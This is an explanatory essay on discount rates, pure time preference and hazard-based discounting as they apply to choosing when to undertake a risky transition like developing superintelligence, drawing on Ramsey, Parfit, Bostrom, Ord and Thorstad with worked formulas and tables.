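# Pure time preference, discounting and the best date for a risky technological transition

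## The timing problem and the vocabulary of discounting

The timing problem is when a society should take a dangerous step that it can take only once. It belongs partly to decision theory and partly to welfare economics. The step, or transition, either succeeds and makes life much better or much safer, or ends in catastrophe. Research can lower the chance of catastrophe, which is a reason to wait. But while a society waits, it goes without the benefits and remains exposed to other dangers, such as war and pandemics. Most recent discussion concerns superintelligence, meaning artificial intelligence far more capable than any human, though a large geoengineering project could pose the same problem.

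The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares choosing when to develop superintelligence to choosing when to have heart surgery. A patient with advanced coronary disease faces a small risk of death each day, which adds up over time. An operation carries a much larger risk on the day, but gives the patient many good years if it works. The patient might do well to wait for a better surgeon, but not forever. Bostrom proposes this comparison as an alternative to Russian roulette, in which a player who declines to pull the trigger faces no risk.

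How well the surgery analogy fits depends on who the patient is. Everyone now alive will die without some radical change in medicine, so for individuals the underlying disease is real and fairly quick. For humanity as a whole, the disease is extinction from other causes, which could be very slow. But any constant hazard, however small, makes extinction almost certain eventually. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) define the hazard rate as the probability of catastrophe per period and derive the chance of survival from the hazards added up over time. At a steady 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 90% chance of lasting a century and a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. They point out that long-run survival would be impossible if technology stood still at a level where the hazard stayed above zero, so stopping there would also be a gamble, with the risk spread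 over time.

The best date for a risky technological transition depends on both the hazards and how much weight the benefits get, because most of the benefits arrive after the risk and many go to people not yet born. Under equal weighting, welfare counts the same whenever it occurs and whoever has it. Hazard-based discounting gives later welfare less weight, but only because it may never occur. Pure time preference gives it less weight merely because it is later. Some people instead weight welfare by who receives it, either counting only people now alive or giving less weight to people not yet born.

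### Why a later benefit might count for less

Economists face the same issue whenever a government weighs a cost today against a benefit decades away. In *Discounting for climate change*, Greaves asks how much consumption a society should give up now to have one more unit of it later, where "consumption" is broad and can include clean air or safety. The largest sacrifice worth making is the discount factor for that later time, and the social discount rate is the yearly rate at which the factor shrinks as that time gets further away. Small differences in the rate matter a great deal over long periods. A unit of consumption a century away is worth 37% of a unit today at a rate of 1% a year, but only 5% at 3%.

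The usual starting point for choosing the rate is the Ramsey rule:

social discount rate = δ + ηg

The Ramsey equation is named after Frank Ramsey, whose 1928 paper on saving founded this branch of economics. The equation does not appear in that paper, as Beard and Kaczmarek note in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*.

The symbol g stands for the growth rate of consumption per person, and η (eta) measures how quickly an extra unit of consumption loses its value to people as they get richer. Suppose consumption grows at 2% a year, so that it doubles in about 35 years. If η is 1, an extra pound at the end of that period adds half as much to someone's welfare as an extra pound now. If η is 2, it adds a quarter as much. The product ηg is therefore a discount for expected wealth, and someone who cares as much about people in 2100 as about people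 today can accept it. If later people are poorer, g is negative and so is ηg.

The remaining term, δ (delta), is the rate of pure time preference, the yearly rate at which welfare itself counts for less merely because it comes later. In its guidance on appraising public projects, the UK government describes it as "impatience". Ramsey thought it "ethically indefensible", but many economists disagree.

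The Ramsey rule follows from how fast the welfare value of extra consumption falls over time. Let u(c) be the welfare that a person gets from consumption c, and u′(c) the welfare from one extra unit. An extra unit at time t then adds e^(−δt) · u′(c(t)) to total discounted welfare. The first factor shrinks at rate δ, and the second shrinks at rate ηg because consumption grows at rate g and each 1% rise in consumption lowers u′ by η%. Their product therefore shrinks at rate δ + ηg, which is the discount rate in the Ramsey rule.

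A low discount rate does not necessarily reflect unusual concern for the future, though people often read it that way. Greaves gives the figures from the best-known dispute in climate economics, in which Nicholas Stern used a rate of 1.4% and William Nordhaus used 5%. Stern set δ at 0.1% and Nordhaus at 1%, which accounts for 0.9 of the 3.6 percentage points between them. The other 2.7 points come from ηg, which depends on how rich they expected later people to be and how much less an extra unit of consumption would then matter.

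Beard and Kaczmarek explain that Stern included his 0.1% for the chance that humanity goes extinct and nobody is there to benefit, so even this rate is not pure time preference in the strict sense. Economists often fold this separate reason for discounting into δ because the arithmetic is the same. A benefit that has a 0.1% chance each year of never arriving loses expected value at 0.1% a year. The ethics are different, because a person who discounts only for extinction gives full weight to every life that occurs.

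British practice shows how easily the reasons for discounting get mixed. Until this year the Treasury's headline rate of 3.5% consisted of 0.5% for pure time preference, 2% for growing wealth and 1% for "catastrophic risk". Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, recommended 3%, and the University of York (2026) reported in November that the government had adopted it. Freeman and Groom kept a 1% term for risk but redefined it as a premium for projects whose benefits rise and fall with the wider economy. They also subtracted half a point for rare economic disasters. The old term for catastrophe raised the rate and this one lowers it, because provision for the future becomes worthless if a disaster leaves no survivors but more valuable if it leaves survivors poor.

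A headline rate of this sort would therefore be wrong for a model of the transition. Such a model can measure welfare directly, which already accounts for the wealth of later people, so adding ηg would count that wealth twice. Bostrom makes the same point about mortality: a model with its own term for the chance of dying should not also include that chance in the discount rate. With both removed, the discount rate contains only δ. Beard and Kaczmarek cite the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's caution that discounting suits only the background risk of extinction. A danger that a decision itself creates should be counted against that decision, so the model needs a separate term for the chance that the transition fails.

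### The common model

The following model is Bostrom's, in slightly different notation. He applies it to people now alive, with death as the background hazard, but the same algebra applies to humanity as a whole, with extinction as the hazard.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p(t) | Transition risk: the probability of catastrophe if the transition happens at time t |
| p₀ | Transition risk today |
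| r | Yearly rate at which transition risk falls (economists often use this letter for the social discount rate) |
| m | Background hazard: the yearly chance, before the transition, of losing the chance to benefit from it |
| m₁ | Later hazard: the same yearly chance after a successful transition |
| q₀, q₁ | Value of a year before the transition, and of a year after a successful one |
| δ | Pure time preference (Bostrom's ρ) |
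| V | Prize: the value, at the moment of success, of everything that follows |
| p* | Risk threshold: the transition risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile |
| t* | Best waiting time |
| w | Future weight: the weight on the welfare of people not yet born, where existing people have weight 1 |

Transition risk falls exponentially:

p(t) = p₀ · e^(−rt)

If r is 0.1, the risk halves about every seven years and never quite reaches zero. (A fall of exactly 10% a year makes r about 0.105; the examples below round it to 0.1.)

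Before the transition, each year is worth q₀ if the society survives to see it. The probability of surviving to time t is e^(−mt), and pure time preference multiplies the value of what happens then by e^(−δt), so the combined discount factor is e^(−(m+δ)t). While the society waits, background hazard and impatience therefore discount the future in the same way. A year of waiting reduces the value of what follows by the same proportion whether m is 2% and δ is zero or m is zero and δ is 2%.

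After a success they come apart. The hazard drops from m to m₁, but a person who discounts the future goes on discounting it. If the quality of life and the hazard are both constant from then on, the prize is

V = q₁ / (m₁ + δ)

A higher δ increases the loss from delay but also reduces the gain from the transition, so it can move the best date earlier or later.

Catastrophe is assumed to be worth zero. For extinction or death, this only sets the zero point of the scale, but it excludes outcomes worse than nothing, such as survival in misery. The assumption can still accommodate partial disasters because, as Bostrom notes, p can stand for the expected share of the population that dies.

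With those pieces in place, the value of planning a transition at time t is

W(t) = [q₀ / (m + δ)] · (1 − e^(−(m+δ)t)) + e^(−(m+δ)t) · (1 − p(t)) · V

The first term is the value of life during the wait. The second is the value of a successful transition, multiplied by the probability of success and discounted for hazards and impatience during that wait.

### When waiting stops being worthwhile

The best date comes most easily from asking what one more moment of waiting would change. Suppose the society has reached time t intact. If it waits a little longer, the transition risk falls at the rate r·p, and every reduction in risk is a better chance at V. The society also enjoys a little more of life as it is, at q₀ a year. Waiting therefore brings in

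r·p·V + q₀

per year. Against this, the society already holds a prospect worth (1 − p)V, the prize times the chance of winning it. Delay wears that prospect away through background hazard and pure time preference, at a yearly cost of

(m + δ)(1 − p)V

Early on, when p is high, there is a lot of risk left to remove and the prospect at stake is poor, so waiting pays. As p falls, the gain shrinks and the cost grows. They cross once, where

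r·p·V + q₀ = (m + δ)(1 − p)V

Moving the terms in p to one side gives p·V·(m + δ + r) = (m + δ)V − q₀, and dividing through by V gives the threshold:

p* = [(m + δ) − q₀/V] / (m + δ + r)

If today's risk is already at or below p*, the best date is now. Otherwise the society should wait until the risk has fallen to p*. Setting p₀ · e^(−rt*) equal to p* and solving for time gives

t* = ln(p₀/p*) / r

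If V is no larger than q₀/(m + δ), the value of continuing forever without the transition, then p* is zero or negative and the transition is never worth any risk.

Suppose a year of present life is worth 1 and the prize is worth 500. Background hazard and pure time preference are each 1% a year, r is 0.1, and today's risk is 40%. Waiting a year then gains 0.1 × 0.4 × 500 + 1 = 21 and loses 0.02 × 0.6 × 500 = 6, so the society should wait. The gain and loss are both 8.5 at the threshold risk of 15%, which is reached after 9.8 years.

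Changing only the speed of safety progress produces a pattern that may be surprising:

| r | Risk threshold p* | Best wait from a risk of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 60% | None |
| 0.03 | 36% | 3.5 years |
| 0.05 | 26% | 8.8 years |
| 0.10 | 15% | 9.8 years |
| 0.20 | 8% | 7.9 years |
| 0.50 | 3.5% | 4.9 years |

Faster progress always lowers the risk that the society should accept, but it does not always lengthen the wait. The wait is short when progress is very slow, because waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the delay, and when progress is very fast, because the risk soon falls to an acceptable level. Bostrom finds the same pattern across his cases, with the longest delays at fairly slow rates of progress.

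It also helps to write the threshold as a product:

p* = [1 − q₀/((m + δ)V)] × [(m + δ)/(m + δ + r)]

The bracket containing V is the highest risk worth taking if the choice were now or never, which is 90% in the invented case. The bracket containing r corrects for being able to wait. Here it is one sixth, which lowers the highest acceptable risk from 90% to 15%. Much of the disagreement about acceptable risk may come from this correction alone. Two people with the same values and forecasts could disagree about whether a 50% risk is worth taking or far too high, if one compares making the transition now with never making it and the other compares it with making the transition ten years from now.

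The product also limits how much risk a valuable future can justify. However large V becomes, the bracket containing it cannot exceed 1, so p* cannot exceed (m + δ)/(m + δ + r), which is 17% in the invented case. Even an infinitely valuable prize would raise the acceptable risk in that case by less than two percentage points, because a larger prize also means more to lose by going too early.

### An overwhelming prize without time preference

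The ceiling is the whole answer in the simplest model of this kind, which Binder published in 2021. Bostrom describes it as a minimalist model that trades accumulated background risk against the one-off risk of the transition. The aim is only to maximise the probability that humanity gets safely through. In the notation above, δ is zero and V is so large that q₀/V vanishes: nothing that happens during the wait matters except whether humanity survives it. The threshold becomes

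p* = m / (m + r)

At that point, the chance of a successful transition, 1 − p, is growing at the same yearly rate, m, at which background hazards reduce the chance of reaching the transition.

With a background hazard of 0.1% a year and transition risk falling by 10% a year, the threshold is a transition risk of about 1%. If the transition risk starts at 20%, humanity should wait about 30 years. Its overall chance of survival is then 96%, compared with 80% if it makes the transition immediately. Waiting another 30 years would nearly eliminate the transition risk but double the exposure to the background hazard, and the overall chance of survival would fall to 94%.

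The threshold p* depends heavily on the background hazard m, which nobody knows well. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the annual risk of human extinction from natural hazards, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, is below one in 870,000. If those were the only background hazards, the threshold would fall from 1% to roughly 0.001%. A government that feared for its own survival in a nuclear war might assume a hazard of 1% a year, which would raise the threshold to 9%. The dates change much less than the thresholds because the waiting time depends on the logarithm of p*. From the same starting risk of 20%, the wait is about 98 years with natural hazards alone and 8 years with a hazard of 1%. Even the 98-year figure assumes that safety improves at a steady 10% a year throughout, which would be hard for any research programme to sustain. If progress stalled and later picked up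 again, the gain and loss from waiting could cross more than once, and the formula might pick the wrong date.

The common model fixes the path of risk in advance and treats the transition as a single act. Bostrom also considers decision-makers who learn from safety tests as they go, and who can build a system and then pause before deploying it. The common model has only one decision-maker, so it omits the pressure to move before a rival does. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan models this pressure in the race to build artificial general intelligence.

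## Equal weight for every generation

In the common model, equal weighting sets δ to zero. A society that accepts it has no reason to hurry out of impatience, but may have other reasons, such as the danger of nuclear war while it waits. Equal weighting is a much older idea than the timing problem. Henry Sidgwick held in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that when people live does not affect the value of their happiness, so a utilitarian should care about posterity as much as about the living. He allowed for uncertainty about how an action will affect later people and whether there will be any.

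Economists who shared this view tried to explain why most people feel otherwise. Arthur Pigou blamed a defect in the human "telescopic faculty" that makes distant pleasures look small, as distant objects do. Beard and Kaczmarek quote his conclusion that the state should protect the future "in some degree" against this irrational discounting. Ramsey (1928) wrote in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* that discounting later enjoyments is "ethically indefensible" and "arises merely from the weakness of the imagination".

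Ramsey offered no further argument for the remark, which comes in a list of assumptions behind a calculation of how much of its income a nation should save. The calculation does show how to plan without discounting. Many plans can give a community that lasts forever infinite total welfare, so comparing totals doesn't show which is best. Ramsey instead assumed a highest attainable rate of enjoyment, which he called Bliss, and looked for the plan with the smallest total shortfall from it. On that plan, the rate of saving times the value of an extra pound always equals the gap between Bliss and current enjoyment. In his illustration, a family with £500 a year should save about £300. He admitted that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest, and critics still object that equal weighting requires too much of people.

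He also worked through the case with discounting, using a rate that halves the weight of an enjoyment every century (about 0.7% a year). He insisted that the rate be constant. Suppose people in 1928 discounted heavily for the first fifty years and lightly after that. They would compare 2000 with 2050 at the light rate, but people alive in 2000 would make the same comparison at the heavy rate and would want to change the plan.

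Beard and Kaczmarek suspect that Ramsey's own views were different. Elsewhere he wrote that he saw time in perspective, and that the eventual death of everything had a present value of "almost nothing". Appealing to his authority therefore settles little. The diagnosis he shared with Pigou also settles little, because a preference can come from a weak imagination and still be defensible on other grounds. The basic argument for δ = 0, which Beard and Kaczmarek quote from the philosopher Simon Caney, is that there is no reason to give fundamental moral importance to someone's location in time. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, notes that moral philosophers broadly agree, though he suspects they have neglected the reasons people have to favour those close to them.

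### Parfit on the usual reasons for discounting

Derek Parfit gave the fullest defence of equal weighting. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, he attacked the widespread belief that policymakers may care less about the remote effects of their decisions. He developed the case in an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and returned to it with the economist Tyler Cowen in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992). Parfit grants much of what defenders of discounting say, but argues that each of their reasons concerns something that only tends to accompany later effects, and that policymakers should count that factor directly.

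Predictions about the distant future are often wrong, but that uncertainty is no reason to give later deaths less weight. An engineer choosing a site for nuclear waste may reasonably expect someone to find a cure for radiation sickness within four centuries. The engineer should then assign a lower probability to deaths in 400 years, but those deaths would matter just as much if they happened. Uncertainty also does not grow at a fixed yearly rate, and some predictions become safer as they reach further ahead. For example, everyone now alive is more certain to be dead in 2200 than in 2100.

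Parfit admits that the argument from opportunity cost is harder to answer. People can often reinvest an early benefit to produce more benefits, so they lose something by waiting. But this applies only to benefits that can be reinvested. If a new airport destroys beautiful countryside, walkers lose pleasure next year that they could not have reinvested. Parfit also considers a policy that may cause genetic deformities. A government that plans to compensate the victims can set aside less money today for a child affected in twenty years than for one affected next year, because the fund will grow. The later deformity is cheaper to compensate, but just as bad for the child. If the government never pays, the saving is irrelevant, but an official who has already built it into a discount rate may not notice.

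Parfit accepts that benefits to richer people may matter less, but objects that a discount rate reduces the weight of benefits to everyone born later, including those who turn out to be poor. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that the question is also who should pay to help them. If the world keeps getting richer, the rich of 2150 will be able to help the poor of 2150 at less cost to themselves than anyone today could. This is a good reason for the present generation to spend less on later poverty, but a weak reason to risk the survival of everyone who comes later, because rich descendants cannot compensate for a catastrophe that prevents them from existing.

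Parfit treats special relations in a similar way. Parents may favour their children, and perhaps a generation may favour the next one over its remote descendants. But even strangers count for something, so under a discount based on kinship, the weight given to later generations should level off above zero instead of shrinking forever. He also doubts that such a discount applies to serious harms. The American government may spend more on its own citizens than on foreigners, but this would not justify moving nuclear tests to the Indian Ocean so that the fallout killed foreigners instead.

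Some economists say that a democratic government must discount because its voters do. Parfit answers that this argument concerns what a government may do when its voters hold a moral view, not whether that view is correct. Others fear that without discounting, small benefits stretching far into the future could justify any sacrifice today. Parfit thinks they should put a limit on sacrifice instead. A society might be able to prevent either a small catastrophe soon or a large one much later. A discount rate can favour preventing the small one even if preventing the large one would require no extra sacrifice from anybody.

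The common model already has separate terms for hazards, transition risk and quality of life, so δ discounts only for time itself. Parfit compares this to discounting by some percentage per yard of distance, which nobody would propose, even though our obligations to people farther away also tend to be weaker.

The comparison with distance is persuasive but not conclusive. Beard and Kaczmarek think time differs from space in a way that matters, because people can affect only what comes after them. But they also call it absurd to hold that present welfare is simply better than future welfare. They disagree with Parfit about how much concern people owe to welfare at different times, given their own position in time. Parfit can show that the reasons on his list fail to justify a discount for time, but this alone cannot settle the disagreement, because he cannot show that the list is complete.

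### What a constant rate does over centuries

The compounding argument is more forceful because it starts from the consequences of discounting and reasons back from them. Parfit writes that at 5% a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years, a conclusion he calls "outrageous". His arithmetic is slightly off, though the error doesn't affect the argument. Compounding 5% over the 399 years between the deaths gives about 285 million, and reaching a billion takes roughly 425 years.

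A constant rate δ, compounded yearly, makes one death now equal in weight to (1 + δ)ⁿ deaths n years from now:

| Yearly rate | After 100 years | After 500 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 deaths | 1.6 deaths | 2.7 deaths |
| 1% | 2.7 deaths | 145 deaths | 21,000 deaths |
| 5% | 132 deaths | 39 billion deaths | 1.5 × 10²¹ deaths |

Lowering the discount rate only postpones the problem. A defender of discounting can fairly say that Parfit's 5% is too high, since he chose it because economists commonly used rates of 5% and 10%, and much of such a rate usually reflects expected wealth, not pure time preference. But even at 1%, one death today outweighs a billion deaths about 2,080 years from now, and at 0.1% the same happens after about 20,700 years. Letting the rate fall over time can keep these ratios from growing so large, but then successive generations disagree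 about the same plan, as Ramsey described.

Cowen and Parfit imagine a person of 21 today who must soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted an extra helping of dessert. If we discount welfare at 1% a year, a unit of welfare in Cleopatra's time counts as much as about 700 million units today. At that rate, she would have been right to take the dessert unless the years the patient loses are worth more than 700 million desserts.

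Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, have moved the example further back in time. Suppose people living 10,000 years ago could have had a trivial pleasure in exchange for everything that civilisation has since become. At 0.5% a year, the pure time preference in the Treasury's old rate, a century of life for all eight billion people now alive would have counted for less than a hundredth of a second of one life then, so a slightly better meal would have been worth more. Probably nobody alive today would call that a reasonable trade.

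The example supposes that the ancestors knew what would happen, although nobody 10,000 years ago faced such a choice or could have foreseen its effects. Ignorance is already a reason to lower the probabilities, which answers some people's objection that the example proves little because discounting is a sensible response to ignorance. Extinction is also one of the few events with predictable effects on the remote future. Nobody can say what people will want in the year 12,000, but there will be no people then if humanity dies out this century.

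The argument is therefore strong against any constant positive δ over very long periods. It is much weaker against discounting over a few decades, where a rate of 0.1% or even 1% implies no such extreme trade-offs. Whether this difference matters for the timing problem depends on how much of the transition's benefit lies in the far future.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated how much is lost by delaying space colonisation. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, and a civilisation spread across many galaxies could use it to support an enormous number of good lives. Even counting only biological humans, he estimated that each second of delay loses about a hundred trillion potential lives. That is a strong reason to develop technology quickly, but Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more, because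 human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential threatens all of that future.

The phrase in the title of Bostrom's paper now usually refers to the loss if expansion into space fails or goes badly, according to the reference entry *Astronomical waste*. Bostrom was writing about the loss from starting late. The timing problem depends on how the two losses compare.

Suppose that a good future yields the same value every year until a fixed end T years from now, and that the chance of never getting it is p. A delay of D years removes D of the T good years. If the delay also lowers p by an amount Δ, it breaks even when

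(1 − p + Δ)(T − D) = (1 − p)T

which gives

D = ΔT / (1 − p + Δ)

The denominator is never more than 1, so D is at least ΔT. If T is a billion years and Δ is one percentage point, D is at least ten million years. Bostrom gives the figure as "over 10 million years" because galaxies last for billions of years. If the risk starts at 20%, the same percentage point is worth a delay of 12.3 million years.

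The exchange rate depends heavily on the length of the future and on δ. Here are the delays that would be worth accepting to bring a risk of 20% down to 19%:

| How long the good future lasts | Pure time preference | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|---|
| A billion years | 0 | 12.3 million years |
| A million years | 0 | 12,300 years |
| A thousand years | 0 | 12.3 years |
| A billion years | 0.1% | 12.4 years |
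| A billion years | 1% | 1.2 years |

A pure time preference of 0.1% has almost the same effect on the exchange rate as cutting the future from a billion years to a thousand. So people who agree about the risks and about what a good future would contain can still disagree completely about delay.

Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should try above all to raise the probability of a good future, and should care about speed only where it does not reduce safety. The delays people can realistically influence last years or decades. A decade is one hundred-millionth of a billion-year future, so even a tiny reduction in existential risk outweighs a decade's delay.

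The ten million years is a price, though, and does not mean that anyone should wait that long. If safety research lowers the transition risk by 10% a year, a society buys its risk reduction much more cheaply. In the common model with a future of fixed length, each year of waiting costs a share of the prospect equal to m + 1/T, the background hazard plus the year lost from the end. The threshold is then

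p* = (m + 1/T) / (m + 1/T + r)

With no background hazard, T at a billion years and r at 0.1, the threshold is one in a hundred million. Starting from a risk of 20%, the society would reach it after 168 years. A background hazard of 0.1% a year brings the wait down to about 30 years, the same answer as in the model that leaves out the lost year altogether. For someone who gives every generation equal weight, the lateness of the benefits hardly affects the date. The danger of not surviving the wait does. (With no background hazard and an endless future, the threshold would be zero and the formula would give no date, which critics count against equal weighting.)

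The exchange rate in Bostrom's calculation depends on both δ = 0 and the total utilitarian view, on which more good lives make the world better. It therefore treats the absence of a happy life as a loss comparable to the loss of a life someone is living. A person could believe that a death in 400 years is as bad as a death today, which is all that Parfit's argument about nuclear waste requires, and still deny that failing to create people is bad in the same way. That person would give equal weight to everyone who will exist but would have no reason to make sacrifices for a larger population in distant galaxies.

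The calculation also assumes that a catastrophe leaves nothing of value. If superintelligent systems replaced humanity and flourished, a utilitarian who counted their welfare might think that much of the future's value had been preserved. If half of it were, cutting a 20% risk by one percentage point would justify about 5.5 million years of delay instead of 12.3 million. This is still far longer than any delay under discussion, so safety still ranks above speed. The ranking depends more heavily on the assumption that a successful transition secures a billion years. If later dangers would end civilisation within a thousand years anyway, the same reduction in risk would justify about twelve years of delay.

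### When faster progress also brings the end closer

Bostrom assumed that delay loses some value, however small. Whether it does depends on what eventually ends humanity. Toby Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* treats the value of the future as the area under a curve of humanity's value at each moment. Reducing existential risk makes it more likely that humanity gets the whole area. Advancing progress shifts the curve to the left, so that each stage arrives sooner.

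Ord (2024), in *On the value of advancing progress*, shows that the value of advancing progress depends on whether doing so also brings forward the end of humanity. Suppose a burst of research puts every kind of progress a year ahead, and that a year of human life is worth 1 today and 10 at the end of history. If an outside event, such as the last stars burning out, fixes the date of the end, humanity skips a year worth 1 and gains an extra year worth 10, so the advance is worth 9. But if humanity's own technology causes the end, the end may also come a year earlier. Humanity then skips the year worth 1 and gains nothing in return, so the advance is worth −1.

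People tend to miss this because they compare the two curves year by year. With the advance, life is better in every year before the end, but history ends one year sooner. Without discounting, that lost year counts in full, however far away it is.

Ord argues that so little is known about the link between progress and extinction that the standard case for speeding everything up is doubtful, though he does not conclude that progress is bad. He thinks people should either study the link or try to advance some kinds of progress relative to others. The second option matters for the timing problem because a society can postpone a dangerous transition without postponing everything else. If it continues safety research while it waits, it changes the order in which advances arrive, which may affect whether humanity survives. If it stops safety research too, it only moves the same risky transition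 to a later date.

Discounting could rescue the general case for speed. If the end of humanity is thousands of years off, even a small positive δ gives the lost year almost no weight, while the improvements of the next few decades keep most of their value. Ord anticipates this reply in a passage quoted in *Responses to Toby Ord's 'critique' of progress studies*, writing that an argument for progress that worked only because of impatience would be about "robbing tomorrow to pay for today". This will trouble anyone who already finds Parfit's nuclear waste example outrageous, but someone who thinks people are entitled to favour their own generation will want a separate argument for why they are not entitled to here.

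## Discounting only for the chance that there is no future

Someone who rejects pure time preference can still give less weight to welfare in the year 3000 than to welfare next year, because there may be nobody alive in 3000. The arithmetic of this hazard-based discounting comes from the economics of individual lifetimes. In *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, Yaari (1965) studied how people should plan their spending when they do not know how long they will live, and multiplied the value of consumption at each future date by the probability of being alive then. If the yearly chance of dying is a constant m, that probability is e^(−mt), the same survival factor as in the common model. Stern's 0.1% applies this method to a whole society, with extinction in place of death.

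A discount rate that comes from a hazard can also change over time without making later generations want to change the plan. Ramsey wanted a constant rate to avoid that problem. Halevy, in *Diminishing Impatience*, shows that people with consistent preferences become less impatient about later dates if the hazard falls. Suppose a society expects fifty dangerous years and then safety. It discounts heavily across the dangerous years and lightly after them. The people who reach the safe years will discount lightly too, because the danger was tied to particular dates that have passed, so they have no reason to change the plan.

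Ord defends hazard-based discounting in an appendix to *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risk. He sets δ to zero. He also leaves out the discount for expected wealth, because it applies to extra money for people who are already rich, whereas extinction would take away the whole future. He therefore discounts only for the chance of catastrophe, which he thinks people may be able to reduce. Each reduction would lengthen the expected future and so make further reductions more valuable.

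At Stern's rate, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century. The essay *Extinction risk and longtermism* applies the same rate to longer periods and finds a 99.3% chance of extinction within 5,000 years and less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving for 10,000. It accepts the figure for a century as plausible but treats the others as far too pessimistic. This objection concerns the accuracy of the forecast that a planner makes by compounding a hazard, while Parfit's was about how much later deaths matter.

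### Danger before and after the transition

In the common model, the hazard before the transition, m, and the hazard after it, m₁, have opposite effects on the best date. A higher m makes waiting more dangerous, so the society should accept more transition risk and go sooner. A higher m₁ makes the world after the transition less secure, which reduces the gain from reaching it. The society then loses less by delaying and should wait for a lower transition risk.

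Without pure time preference, the prize is q₁/m₁, and substituting this into the threshold gives

p* = (m − m₁ · q₀/q₁) / (m + r)

The table assumes that a year after the transition is twice as good as a year before it, that r is 0.1 and that today's transition risk is 20%.

| Yearly hazard before | Yearly hazard after | Risk threshold | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | 0.99% | 30 years |
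| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.94% | 31 years |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.50% | 37 years |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.25% | 44 years |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0 | Forever |
| 1% | None | 9.1% | 8 years |
| 1% | 1% | 4.5% | 15 years |

If the hazard stays at 0.1% after the transition, the threshold is half what it would be if the transition ended the hazard, and the wait is about seven years longer. If the hazard doubles to 0.2%, the shorter future exactly offsets the better life, and no transition risk is worth taking.

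A society that expects a successful transition to make it safe should therefore not apply today's hazard to the years after the transition. The mistake is easy to make because economists often include the chance of extinction in δ, which still applies after the transition. It matters more when the transition brings little besides safety. If life becomes only 10% better, the mistake adds 24 years to the wait, because safety is nearly the whole benefit. It adds only about a year if life becomes ten times better, because the benefit is then large even without counting safety.

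In *Robust Longterm Comparisons*, Ord considers a technology that either causes extinction or makes all later life k times better, without changing later hazards. A society that must adopt it now or never should do so if its chance of survival is above 1/k. The discount rate, later hazards and population size don't affect this choice, because they change the value of the future by the same proportion with or without the technology. For a tenfold improvement, any extinction risk below 90% would be worth taking.

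Ord calls this a little disconcerting, but points out that a bottle of water may be worth a million dollars to someone dying of thirst and still be a bad buy at that price if a nearby shop sells it for a dollar. Being able to wait is like having that shop nearby. If the hazard is 0.1% both before and after the transition and r is 0.1, the highest risk worth taking for the same tenfold improvement is 0.9%.

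### Whether the danger ever falls

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that humanity can count on a safer future. In *High risk, low reward*, he puts the risk of extinction this century at 20% and works out what follows if every later century is just as dangerous.

Let h be the risk in each century, and let each century that humanity survives be worth one unit. The expected future after this century is then worth (1 − h)/h, which is four centuries at a risk of 20% and nearly a thousand at 0.1%. Getting through this century is worth 1/h, including the century itself. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by f·h, so the benefit is f·h multiplied by 1/h, which is f. Even removing all of this century's risk would therefore be worth only one more century. Halving a risk of 20% is worth as much as halving a risk of 2%, because the larger reduction in risk protects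 a proportionally shorter expected future.

Assuming that life keeps getting better raises the value of reducing risk less than one might expect. If the value of a century grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth 4.5 centuries of present life, while cutting it from 0.2% to 0.18% is worth almost 50,000. Without growth, cutting the risk from 20% to 18% in every century is worth only five ninths of a century.

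Thorstad finds that the best way to restore the enormous value of preventing extinction is to assume that the danger is temporary. People call this the "time of perils" hypothesis, after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. The table shows how the value of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%, measured in centuries of present life, depends on how long the danger lasts.

| Later risk per century | 2 centuries of danger | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
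|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

A great effort to survive a dangerous period makes sense only if the period is short and the later risk is very low. Someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend, and probably a long life after it, should put great effort into surviving the weekend. If the same daily risk lasted a year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did, and might do better to enjoy the time they had left.

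Thorstad sees little reason to expect such a fall. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but neither explains how wisdom would make it so much safer. Several countries already contain 5% of the world's population, so even a world government would protect at most twenty times as many people as they do. Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad replies that the worst dangers come from new technology, not from consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system that can deflect asteroids away from Earth can also deflect them towards it. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk this century at one in 10,000, compared with one in six for existential risk as a whole.

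In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the argument that artificial intelligence could end the dangerous period, because it raises too many questions for one paper. The timing problem is largely about that possibility. Optimists expect aligned superintelligence to bring cheap detection of pathogens, local production that can recover from a disaster, and treaties that AI systems enforce for as long as anyone wants. Pessimists expect the threats to persist because an aligned system might later become misaligned, new technologies will bring unimagined dangers, and the means of mass destruction will keep getting cheaper. Even a permanent hazard of one in 10,000 a year would give humanity an expected future of only 10,000 years.

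Much of this is speculation, because nobody has direct evidence about a future world. But pessimists who are very confident have the harder claim to defend, because they need the hazard to stay high in nearly every future humanity might reach, while optimists need a reasonable chance that humanity reaches one stable state and stays there.

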